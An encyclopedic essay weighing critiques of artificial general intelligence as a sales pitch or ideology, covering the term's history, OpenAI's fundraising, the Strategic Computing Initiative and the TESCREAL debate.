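# The critique of artificial general intelligence as a boondoggle or an ideology

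## What AGI means and what its critics allege

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in its broadest sense, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job, such as playing chess or forecasting the weather. AI that far exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks is called superintelligence. AGI is the stated mission of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and several of its rivals have the same goal. Their efforts have drawn enormous investment and close attention from governments.

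Some critics call AGI a boondoggle or an ideology, and sometimes both. They hold that it is less a scientific goal than a story that helps the companies telling it raise money, win political favour and excuse costs. Defenders answer that the concept is sound regardless of who profits from it. The two sides also disagree about what the term means, so any short definition is open to challenge.

The AI systems now in dispute are far more capable than the chatbots of 2023, which wrote fluently but invented references. By December 2026 the leading models work for long stretches without help, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI helped resolve the Riemann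 hypothesis in November 2026. More than a billion people use AI. Methods for making the models act as their developers intend remain imperfect. In September 2026 leading industry figures declared that AGI had arrived, but the argument continued.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued that two technologies could set off an arms race that no government could control. One was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny self-replicating machines would build weapons in vast numbers. The other was "advanced artificial general intelligence", by which he meant "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Such systems would also reason with general knowledge and serve in almost any industrial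 or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They would not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Gubrud feared a war machine that, unlike soldiers and engineers, would never get tired, make mistakes or refuse to take part. The paper called for arms control and was not tied to any project, and the phrase did not spread from it.

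The term spread through Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts to build AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is also real. He asked friends by email for a better one, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2007. Its introduction, quoted in the short history *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024), loosely described AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could solve varied problems in varied contexts. Gubrud had asked whether a machine could take over a person's work, but Goertzel and Pennachin wanted something closer to a mind.

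In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel says that a main goal of his early efforts to promote AGI was to make it "easier for me to attract a lot of money or volunteer research collaborators", though he also wanted to encourage such work by other people. A colleague who had little luck finding investors for him decided that they should first raise the profile of AGI in general, so that money would come more easily afterwards. A workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, followed in 2006, and an annual conference from 2008.

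The admission is plain, but it supports the critics less than it seems to. In the same interview, Goertzel recalled that he and his colleague had paid for the workshop out of their own quite limited funds. There he found that many AI researchers already had AGI ambitions but had kept quiet for fear of damaging their reputations. An interest in AGI was a liability for most people in the field at that time. Although the wish for money explains why Goertzel promoted the term, it doesn't explain why those researchers were already interested.

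Goertzel had doubts about the term too, and in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* he finds a weakness in each of its three words. "Artificial" suggests a tool, and he had more than tools in mind. "General" is a problem because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, so generality can only be a matter of degree. He thinks nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics, and he cites a paper in which Legg and a co-author collected more than seventy definitions. He kept the phrase because it was better than the alternatives.

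The definition that now dominates the debate came from a company, OpenAI, whose April 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This version no longer mentions self-understanding and uses the labour market as its yardstick. The press immediately went back to describing AGI in terms of intelligence. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) told its readers that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people. OpenAI has also used this looser idea. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is a claim about ability and would not require the systems to do anybody's job.

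OpenAI also made a promise in the Charter that is only as firm as the definition of AGI. If a safety-conscious project elsewhere came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it, typically once the project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The company wrote that it expected to need substantial resources, and it soon sought them. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever repeated the definition almost word for word while announcing a new legal structure, intended in particular to raise more capital.

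### "Boondoggle" and "ideology"

Merriam-Webster defines the modern sense of *boondoggle* as "a wasteful or impractical project or activity often involving graft". Robert Link, a Boy Scout, coined the word in the 1920s for a braided cord that scouts wore. *Where did the word “boondoggle” come from?* (Klein, 2015) traces its use as an insult to 1935, when New York aldermen found that a federal relief agency had spent more than $3 million on training for the unemployed that included ballet, shadow puppetry and making boondoggles. Republican opponents of President Franklin D. Roosevelt cited this training as proof that his relief spending was a waste. An agency official replied that the trainees would teach children in poor districts who would otherwise be on the streets.

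Even the original boondoggle had a defence, based on what the money bought and what would have happened without it. Critics who call AGI a boondoggle usually make the same kind of charge that the original faced, that it costs a great deal and delivers little, and add that it continues because it benefits those who run it.

"Ideology" is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) warns that its uses diverge so far that the term may have no conceptual unity. The most useful distinctions here come from the philosopher Raymond Geuss's *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), part of which is reprinted in Eagleton's *Ideology* (1994). Geuss first sets aside a neutral sense, in which anthropologists may use "ideology" for whatever beliefs, attitudes and rituals a group has. AI researchers have an ideology in this sense, as does any other group. To use the word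 in its critical sense is to accuse people of being deluded about themselves, their society or their own interests. Geuss adds that in the interesting cases the delusion is something other than a simple factual mistake.

He then identifies three ways a set of beliefs could be ideological in this bad sense. The divine right of kings can illustrate all three.

The beliefs may be faulty in what they say and how well the evidence supports them, which Geuss calls their epistemic properties. For example, there is no good evidence that God appoints kings, and the doctrine presents a human arrangement as a fact about the universe. *Theories of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson, 2025) has a slightly different emphasis, on defects in how people form the beliefs and pass them on.

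The fault may instead lie in what the beliefs do. The doctrine of divine right, for example, keeps subjects obedient whether or not anybody designed it to. The weak version of this functional answer is only that a belief has effects that suit the powerful. The strong version adds that the belief exists, or lasts, because it has those effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone who makes the stronger claim must identify a mechanism by which useful beliefs spread and useless ones die out. It is easy to imagine such a mechanism for AGI, in which investors back the founders who promise it and founders who promise less run out of money, but it would take evidence to show that this happens.

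Geuss's remaining answer is genetic, meaning that it concerns a belief's origins. Suppose people believe in the divine right of kings because the king paid the clergy to preach it. Some critics think this history is a conclusive reason to drop the belief. Others reply that a belief with a disreputable origin can still be true, and that rejecting it for its origin alone is the genetic fallacy.

### Four claims in one critique

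Applied to AGI, the two words break up into four claims:

- The motive claim: developers promote AGI because they gain from doing so.
- The function claim: talk of AGI has the effect of serving developers, whatever they intend or believe.
- The coherence claim: "AGI" picks out nothing definite enough to build, measure or predict.
- The waste claim: the money and attention given to AGI buy less than they would elsewhere.

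Critics tend to make these allegations together. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, makes them all within a few pages of a 2025 report. It describes the promise of imminent AGI as central to the companies' "sales pitch for investment", which points to a motive. It argues that the claim that AGI is always on the horizon has a "market-preserving function", because it keeps money flowing into computing power that a handful of firms control. It complains of an endemic lack of clarity about what AGI is and when it is due. It also draws a lesson about waste from the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American programme of the 1980s that spent a billion dollars of public money on general advances in AI and failed to meet its own goals.

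*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) defines "deep hype" as a long-running promise to transform civilisation at some undefined future date. Because the date and the thing promised are both vague, nobody can check the promise in the present, so it can keep attracting attention and investment for much longer than ordinary hype. On this account, the vagueness of AGI is part of what makes it useful to its promoters, and the coherence claim helps to explain the function claim.

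A critic can reasonably hold all four claims, but it is a mistake to treat evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, the failure of a government programme in the 1980s is relevant to whether large AI projects are a good use of money, but not to whether the head of an AI company today believes his own forecasts.

Each of the claims about motive, function, coherence and waste can be true while the other three are false, as four hypothetical mayors show. The first campaigns for a bridge because her brother sells cement. The plans are exact and the town badly needs the crossing, but the brother loses the contract to a cheaper firm and she gains nothing, so only the motive claim is true. The second mayor cares only about shortening the queue for the ferry. His bridge is well planned and worth its price, but talking about it wins him an election he would otherwise have lost, so only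 the function claim is true. The third sincerely promises "a world-class crossing" but cannot say whether she means a bridge, a tunnel or a better ferry. The promise does not help her with voters, and the money goes on surveys that happen to find a crack in the flood wall in time to mend it, so only the coherence claim is true. The fourth is also sincere, gains nothing and has clear plans, but his bridge will carry forty cars a day while the school roof leaks, so only the waste claim is true.

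The four claims partly overlap with Geuss's three answers. The motive claim is about why developers promote AGI, whereas a genetic criticism is about how people came to believe in it, and a sincere engineer may have got the belief from an insincere salesman. The coherence claim resembles the epistemic criticism, but a vague statement differs from a false one because it does not say enough to be false. The waste claim has no counterpart in Geuss. It is half of the charge that AGI is a boondoggle, and the other half is that the spending continues because somebody benefits. A critic could therefore call AGI an ideology and still think the money well spent, or call the spending a waste and attribute it to honest error.

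Critics often add a fifth charge, that present methods cannot produce AGI. The AI Now Institute cited a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. The models of late 2026 have made that survey much weaker evidence for the charge. The other four charges don't depend on this one. A company can promote a technology for gain even when it is about to work, and a technology that works may still have a muddled definition or cost more than it is worth.

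## The case that AGI is a sales pitch for private and public money

A company that trains large AI models has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity long before it knows what the models will earn. Critics who make the economic case say the promise of AGI persuades investors to cover these costs and governments to help. They are mainly making the function claim, though most also suspect a motive.

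### How the promise works, according to AI Now

The AI Now Institute's broadest complaint, in its 2025 chapter, is that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". A city that wants a hospital normally has to explain why the hospital should come before a school. But AGI's promoters say it would help with medicine, education and almost everything else, so it appears to offer the benefits of every project it competes with. The institute calls it a milestone "so abstract and absolute" that it takes priority by default.

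The institute also objects to treating AGI as inevitable. The usual reasoning is that "if one company doesn't achieve it, another will", and the institute thinks this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI systems that already affect people. A company that stops may only lose its place to a rival, but a government can pass a law that binds every company in the country. Such a law wouldn't bind rivals abroad, and the institute says that both the Biden and Trump administrations used the race as a reason to push American firms ahead, through investment, executive authority and a choice not to regulate.

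Its argument about investment relies on an industry rule of thumb that models improve when developers train them with more data and computing power. If the next increase in scale might bring AGI, there is always a reason to pay for it, and the leading firms are best placed to do so. But if more computing power makes better models, and customers will pay for them, a firm has a reason to buy that power without any promise of AGI, so the promise is needed to explain only the spending beyond what those sales would justify.

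The promise of AGI can also serve as an excuse for present harm. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate. He argued that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change, so it is better to build more data centres and let AI solve the problem. This plan produces emissions now, and it works only if AGI arrives in time and finds something that people would not have found without it, and if people then put the answer into practice. That last step needs the coordination that Schmidt thinks people are bad at. The institute makes the related point that political will, international cooperation and homes for climate refugees do not depend on a new invention.

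The institute also argues that the promise of AGI weakens people who want a say in how AI is used, such as nurses who have pushed for a say in how it enters patient care and parents who have fought facial recognition in classrooms. Its reasoning is that a technology that will supposedly master every field makes the people who build it look like experts in every field. It cites a paper in *Nature* whose authors reported that an automated laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon objected that the authors had missed systematic errors.

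That laboratory used narrow AI, however, and the institute says such fights go back a decade, so talk of AGI can at most have aggravated them. The institute also weakens its case by tying it to the quality of the models. It wrote that the mythology of AGI "masks the shallowness of today's AI models", which is hard to maintain when models solve famous problems in mathematics. The nurses' case doesn't depend on that premise, because staff and patients would have an interest in how the hospital used a model even if it knew more medicine than anyone on the ward.

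### Public money and the Stargate announcement

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, focus more on public money. They call AGI a vague term for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, although a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set a threshold for it of $100 billion in profit. They argue that the vagueness helps executives avoid accountability while taking in "billions in capital investment and, more alarmingly, public spending".

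Hanna and Bender argue that talk of AGI makes it seem that a program that is good at one thing, such as predicting the next word, can take over work in science or public services. They say it also acts as "a cover for abandoning the current social contract", because if machines will soon make everything cheap, there seems less reason to protect wages or fund services now. They cite the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to "crash wages" while the cost of goods falls towards zero, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has imagined giving everyone a share of an AGI's computing power, similar to a basic income. Some of their other examples are about AI in general rather than AGI, such as the California governor Gavin Newsom's proposal of AI as an answer to traffic and homelessness.

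Bender and Hanna turn to private money in *The AI Con*, published the same year. An extract from the book, *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, calls claims that machines are conscious "a tactic to sell you on AI". Bender and Hanna think most people in the industry are trying to get ahead in a crowded market. But they allow that many venture capitalists may just be following fashion, and that others are true believers in AGI with plenty of money to spend. These believers don't fit a simple version of the claim that people promote AGI to make money, because they are buyers.

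Hanna and Bender's main example of the appeal to government is Stargate, a plan for data centres that President Donald Trump announced on 21 January 2025. Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, stood beside him. Son said that "AGI is coming very, very soon", but that AGI was not the goal, because superintelligence would come after it. A promise like this can still be made after AGI is said to have arrived. In November 2026, two months after industry figures declared that AGI had arrived, OpenAI was still pressing ahead with new data centres, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026).

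The money announced for Stargate was private. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intends to invest $500 billion over four years, and names the first equity funders as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm based in Abu Dhabi. The announcement opens with American leadership, hundreds of thousands of jobs and national security, and mentions AGI only once, near the end. At a Stargate site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Stargate is therefore weak evidence that the promise of AGI attracts public spending.

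The government did offer other kinds of help. Trump promised executive orders to secure enough energy for the data centres, Fortune (2025) reported. State and local governments also give up tax revenue to attract such projects. According to Fortune (2026), the group Good Jobs First estimates that an Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has received tax breaks worth $8.2 billion over several decades. Only eleven states disclose which companies benefit. In Abilene, Texas, where Stargate began, residents complained that officials had let the city trade away its tax revenue, according to the advocacy group MediaJustice (2025). In January 2026, OpenAI responded to one of the complaints about public costs by promising to pay for the energy infrastructure that its Stargate sites require, though Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026)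 noted that many details were still unclear.

So the public does pay, but it is less clear that AGI is the reason. Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the company would build data centres such as Hyperion to create "superintelligence". But in Louisiana, where it is building Hyperion, Meta talks about more than 5,000 jobs at the peak of construction and more than 500 afterwards. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* criticises officials for treating data centres as "economic development". That pitch is much older than AGI, and it could also mislead a town into subsidising a car factory.

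AGI probably matters more in national politics. Hanna and Bender say its promise helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate removed it.

### When OpenAI talked about AGI

Better evidence would come from how companies have used the term when they needed money. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, collected some for the AI Now Institute. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) opens at an event in spring 2019, where an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. Altman replied that he had no idea. He said OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return". The audience laughed, but Altman said he believed it, and Merchant sees no reason to doubt him.

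OpenAI is an especially clear case of AGI standing in for a business plan. Merchant traces the term through the company's announcements. When OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015, it spoke of "human-level AI" and said that it did not need to generate a financial return. A month earlier, Elon Musk had written to its founders about the value of "having the public root for us to succeed". By Altman's account, they realised early in 2017 that AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a non-profit could raise. In February 2018 Musk left and OpenAI said that it was broadening its base of funders. The Charter followed in April and put AGI at the centre of the mission for the first time. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and in July it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft under a headline about building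 AGI. The announcement described a future AGI as being like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach.

Merchant concludes that OpenAI most often used the term "AGI" at "crucial junctures in the company's fundraising history", or when it wanted to remind journalists what was at stake. He also thinks the term helped to limit the damage from scandals. In May 2024, after the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, the company announced that it had begun training a model that would bring it closer to AGI.

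The pattern is suggestive, but the largest deal in the timeline does not fit it. Merchant himself points out that Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention AGI in their statement announcing a $10 billion partnership in January 2023. He turns instead to a paper in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in the model GPT-4, but it came out two months after the deal was announced. His timeline is also a selection of notable announcements. To show that fundraising prompted OpenAI to use the term, he would need to compare them with what the company said when it was not looking for money.

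The timing also has an innocent explanation. If the founders did conclude in 2017 that AGI required vast computing power, taking the goal seriously would have led them both to write a charter about it and to look for investors.

Investors' behaviour is another way to test whether AGI works as a sales pitch. Merchant cites figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, showing that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) rose from 1 percent of venture capital investment in AI in 2022 to 18.2 percent in 2023. OpenAI had been promising AGI since 2018, but the jump followed the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, a product anyone could try. Merchant argues that such products were "the demo ideally suited to communicate its potential", meaning AGI's. That may be right, since an investor can like a chatbot and pay extra for what it might become. But Microsoft,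 the biggest backer, did not need to believe in AGI to invest. As Merchant describes the deal, much of the money was credit for Microsoft's own cloud service. In return Microsoft got OpenAI's technology for its products and a share of OpenAI's sales, so it stood to profit from nearly any outcome.

### The name "artificial intelligence"

Some critics trace the sales pitch back to the beginning of the field. Bender (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that the phrase "artificial intelligence" first appeared in a grant proposal, which John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote in 1955 for a summer project at Dartmouth College. She calls it a marketing term even then. McCarthy's group needed a name for a mixed set of research problems, one that would appeal to a funder and set them apart from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring work on cybernetics. McCarthy said openly in a 1973 debate, which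 Merchant quotes, that he invented the term "when we were trying to get money for a summer study".

The project's title was marketing, but so is the title of nearly every grant proposal, and the research it covered matters more. Bender's list of the project's topics includes programming languages, computational complexity and neural networks. After some decades of disappointment, neural networks became the basis of today's leading models.

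Bender has a stronger argument about how people use the label now. They apply "AI" to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate or match faces. The shared name suggests one technology that can learn anything, when these are separate systems built for separate purposes. She is right about these programs, but her argument has less force against the large language models that companies now present as AGI, because one such model can translate, write software and prove theorems.

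Her history also contains evidence that the pitch can fail. American funders cut their support sharply after a critical report by outsiders in 1966, and British funders did the same after another in 1973. Both reports found great enthusiasm and poor results. Researchers call such periods of reduced funding "AI winters", and Bender blames them on earlier overpromising.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

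The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a precedent, calling it "universally acknowledged as a failure". Roland and Shiman reach a more complicated verdict in *Strategic Computing* (2002). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that ran the programme, commissioned their history but later withdrew its support, so the book is not an official defence.

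Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would lead to new kinds of computer, which would run new AI software, and together they would produce intelligent machines that would "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". Kahn wanted to go wherever the research led, but Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress would not pay for that. So at Cooper's urging, DARPA promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots and the navy a battle-management system. Fear of Japan, which had announced its own AI programme, also helped to sell the plan.

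DARPA's accounts confirm the institute's figure of a billion dollars, spent between 1983 and 1993. The programme never achieved machine intelligence, and DARPA cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The worst disappointments were computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). But the work on speech recognition and language met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, and the navy used two of the initiative's expert systems for planning. Another program helped to plan military transport for the 1991 Gulf War, and by some accounts that alone justified all the initiative's spending on AI. Roland and Shiman suspect that the initiative was always "a triumph of packaging over substance", but they also judge that it probably spent its money "as effectively as any government research program, more effectively than most".

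Not everyone accepts that the programme failed. John Alic, who reviewed their book in *Computer technology* (2003), thought it would be "misleading to label the undertaking a failure". Salisbury (2020), the institute's own source, is harsher. She says in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* that the programme promised too much and delivered too little, and that its smaller successes look meagre beside the cost. But even she calls its record in AI "mixed", at best.

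The institute concludes from the episode that progress then, as now, depended on scaling up computing power and data, without revolutionary advances in science. The programme did succeed in computing, where DARPA helped to produce record-breaking machines that split a problem among thousands of processors. Yet, as Salisbury puts it, "throwing more computer power at the problem had not solved it". The expert systems of the time relied on rules that people had written, and a faster computer only applied the same rules faster. Today's models learn from data and improve with scale, so the failure of the older method is poor evidence about the newer one. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the book, suggests that it was too early for many of the programme's goals.

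The way the programme ended is a better parallel for the critics. DARPA turned to high-performance computing, adopted a new set of "grand challenges" and stopped mentioning machine intelligence, without ever announcing that it had given up on it. Money continued to flow through the old budget line, and Congress did not ask for an accounting. Roland and Shiman think that agencies learn to promise whatever they must and to cover up their failures, and they recommend a compulsory review after any project on this scale.

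### Whether AGI differs from any other pitch

Shares in an expensive new technology are claims on profits that mostly do not exist yet, so anyone selling them is pitching the technology's future. Calling AGI a sales pitch is therefore a weak accusation unless critics say what is wrong with this particular pitch.

Merchant answers that no earlier company had promised so much with so little business behind it. Apple made grand claims, but it sold computers in shops. Uber's finances were doubtful, but people liked the app. OpenAI in 2019 had no significant product and no plan for one. That was a fair description then, but by the time Merchant wrote, the company was reporting annualized revenue of $3.4 billion. Whether such revenue can justify the spending is a separate question.

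The AI Now Institute has a better answer, which is that people who offered earlier technical fixes "had to demonstrate how the technology would solve the problem". Someone selling a water filter, for example, has to show that it takes out the dirt. With AGI, the seller can leave the machine to work out the method later. Altman's soft promise and Schmidt's argument about the climate both have this form.

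A defender could reply that no one can say in advance what general ability will produce. A university that hires a brilliant chemist cannot reasonably demand to know what she will discover, but it does look at her record. AI now has a strong record in mathematics and software, so believing promises of further progress there no longer takes much faith. It has no comparable record of getting governments to agree on emissions. The institute's objection is therefore much stronger against some promises than others, though it was stronger against all of them in 2019.

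It also matters who bears the loss if the promise fails. An investor who accepts a vague promise mostly risks money that he or his clients chose to put in, but a government that gives up tax revenue or relaxes a rule takes a risk on behalf of people who may never have heard the pitch. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) worries about the risk to the public, writing that "when policymakers buy the hype, the public pays for it". One danger he describes is "generality debt", which builds up when people put off hard decisions because they expect a future AGI to settle them. If AGI never comes, or cannot settle them, the decisions remain and have become harder.

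Salvaggio wants policymakers to demand specific goals from anyone who invokes AGI. Strategic Computing offers a precedent, since Congress made its funding depend on concrete objectives and milestones. Kahn distrusted such promises, with some reason, because nobody can schedule a discovery. But the stated goals let anyone see that the army had not received the vehicle it was promised.

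## The case that AGI is a belief system

Bender and Hanna allow that some investors in AGI are true believers, and Merchant sees no reason to doubt Altman's sincerity. Some critics treat AGI as a set of beliefs about where history is heading, an argument that doesn't depend on anyone being insincere. They think believers serve the industry better than cynics would. A believer may start an AGI company years before there is money in it, when a cynic would have no reason to.

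### How sincere belief could serve the industry

Émile Torres is a philosopher who spent ten years among people with these beliefs and now criticises them. In an interview for Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Torres argued that the profit motive explains what an oil company does, but only half or less of what an AI company does, and gave DeepMind as an example. In Torres's account, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind because they already expected superintelligence to be the turning point of human history, leading to either utopia or extinction. Google bought the company in 2014 because it hoped to make money.

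This fits Goertzel's memory of researchers who hid their AGI ambitions to protect their reputations. But it also limits the critique, because a powerful industry's interests can't explain why people held the belief when it could damage their careers and the industry didn't yet exist. Those interests could at most explain why the belief later spread.

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who has studied the AI safety community, pointed to grants in an interview as a way the beliefs behind AGI gain influence. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency business, paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching and do research. According to Ahmed, the professors saw the money as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society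 added that non-profits linked to these ideas spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

Grants can spread ideas among people who never decided to adopt them. However, Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in a huge fraud in late 2022, and Ahmed herself said that by 2024 the community was bigger than ever, so it cannot have depended much on his money. Believers were also funding the industry, whereas a simple story of corporate influence would have the industry funding them. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, speaking in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, noted that the AI company Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. This funding is good evidence that their belief served the industry. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that the people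 most vocal about the dangers of AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up its development.

### The seven movements

Gebru and Torres gave this form of the critique its best-known statement in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, "The TESCREAL bundle". They wanted to explain how AGI had become a leading goal of AI research, and they kept meeting the same people under different labels. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, needed nearly all of the labels himself. The acronym saved them from repeating the list, which has seven entries:

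- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically.
- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, which took shape in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism: an AI will one day start to improve itself and quickly leave human intelligence far behind.
- Cosmism: humans or their successors should spread through space and re-engineer it. Goertzel wrote a manifesto for the modern version.
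- Rationalism: a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and make decisions better.
- Effective altruism: a community that uses reason and evidence to improve the world as much as possible.
- Longtermism: the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and says longtermism combines the themes of the others into a single vision of the future, in which people become digital, colonise space and perhaps never die. AGI matters so much to people who accept this vision because it could bring that future about quickly or rule it out for good.

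Gebru was mainly interested in a link with eugenics, and says she was surprised to find it so direct when she had expected it to be subtle. The eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted people with traits they considered desirable to have more children, and everyone else to have fewer. Some of them then asked why anyone who could breed better humans should stop at humans. The word "transhumanism" dates from 1957, according to Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word, was a prominent eugenicist. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to alter individuals directly, without generations of selective breeding. Torres describes modern transhumanism, which emerged in the late 1980s, as the old aim combined with these new methods. Gebru connects this history to AGI through Goertzel, who in her reading wanted AGI as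 a way to create beings that would no longer be human.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, this history has left the racism, ableism and sexism of the old eugenicists widespread in the movement to build AGI, and these prejudices lead to "systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power".

A line of descent alone cannot establish that. It would help to know whether people at AGI companies hold such attitudes more often than other computer scientists, and whether their systems do more harm than systems built without AGI in mind. Torres instead offers examples, such as leading longtermists who have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a writer on race and intelligence. These examples are cause for concern, but collecting the worst remarks from a large movement reveals little about how common they are. AI can also be biased without an ideology of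 AGI behind it. The facial recognition that parents have fought in classrooms, for example, is narrow AI.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's paper, which proposes that researchers build well-scoped systems instead. Jenna Burrell, who edited the journal issue with Metcalf, gave Hendrix the example of a program that only helps diagnose disease. Engineers can specify what such a program should do and test whether it does it, but nobody can write that specification for a machine that should do everything.

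This is the best argument in the paper, and it does not depend on any link between eugenics and ideas about humanity's future. However, general models now do useful work in many fields. A hospital can test a general model on diagnosis just as it would test a narrow program, but it cannot test every other use its staff may find for the model. The argument is therefore still a reason for caution about where people use general models, but no longer a reason to think that such models cannot be useful.

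### Whether the seven movements form one ideology

The most detailed reply, Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, starts by conceding that the idea of TESCREAL can help outsiders to see what everybody in Silicon Valley takes for granted. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI has blood on their hands. Yet both men assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very much alike to a medieval peasant.

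But people can share the premises of a debate without sharing an ideology. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted them all, when an effective altruist may well worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Torres denies this, and has written that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animal welfare are not TESCREALists. Globaia likewise notes that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideas. These qualifications make the theory more accurate, but they also make it less useful, because a critic can no longer infer a person's beliefs from the movement they belong to.

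Torres also argues that pessimists like Yudkowsky and enthusiasts like Andreessen want the same future, and differ in how likely they think it is that AGI will kill us first. That may be true of their hopes, but what they ask governments to do matters more to the industry. The pessimists want the companies stopped, while the enthusiasts want them left alone. If the same beliefs can lead to either demand, knowing that someone holds them isn't enough to predict whether that person will help the industry or obstruct it.

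Much of the argument is about moral philosophy. Torres cites a notorious post in which Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck in the eye, and concluded that the specks were worse. Torres sees this as the kind of calculation that could justify sacrificing living people for a future paradise. Brennan replies that academic ethics is full of repugnant thought experiments, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these ones. But Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of philosophy's conclusions, and that the danger comes from this.

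Brennan also accuses Torres of rejecting technological progress altogether, and quotes a call "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". That is a fair criticism of some of Torres's other writing, but it doesn't apply to the proposal for narrow systems, which involves building technology.

Critics on the left have also objected. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of the technology elite but argue that the label obscures a progressive wing in each of the seven philosophies. Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) discusses the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" with them. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) makes the same point more mildly, arguing that the objectionable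 ideas belong to one conception of AI safety and that people can develop others.

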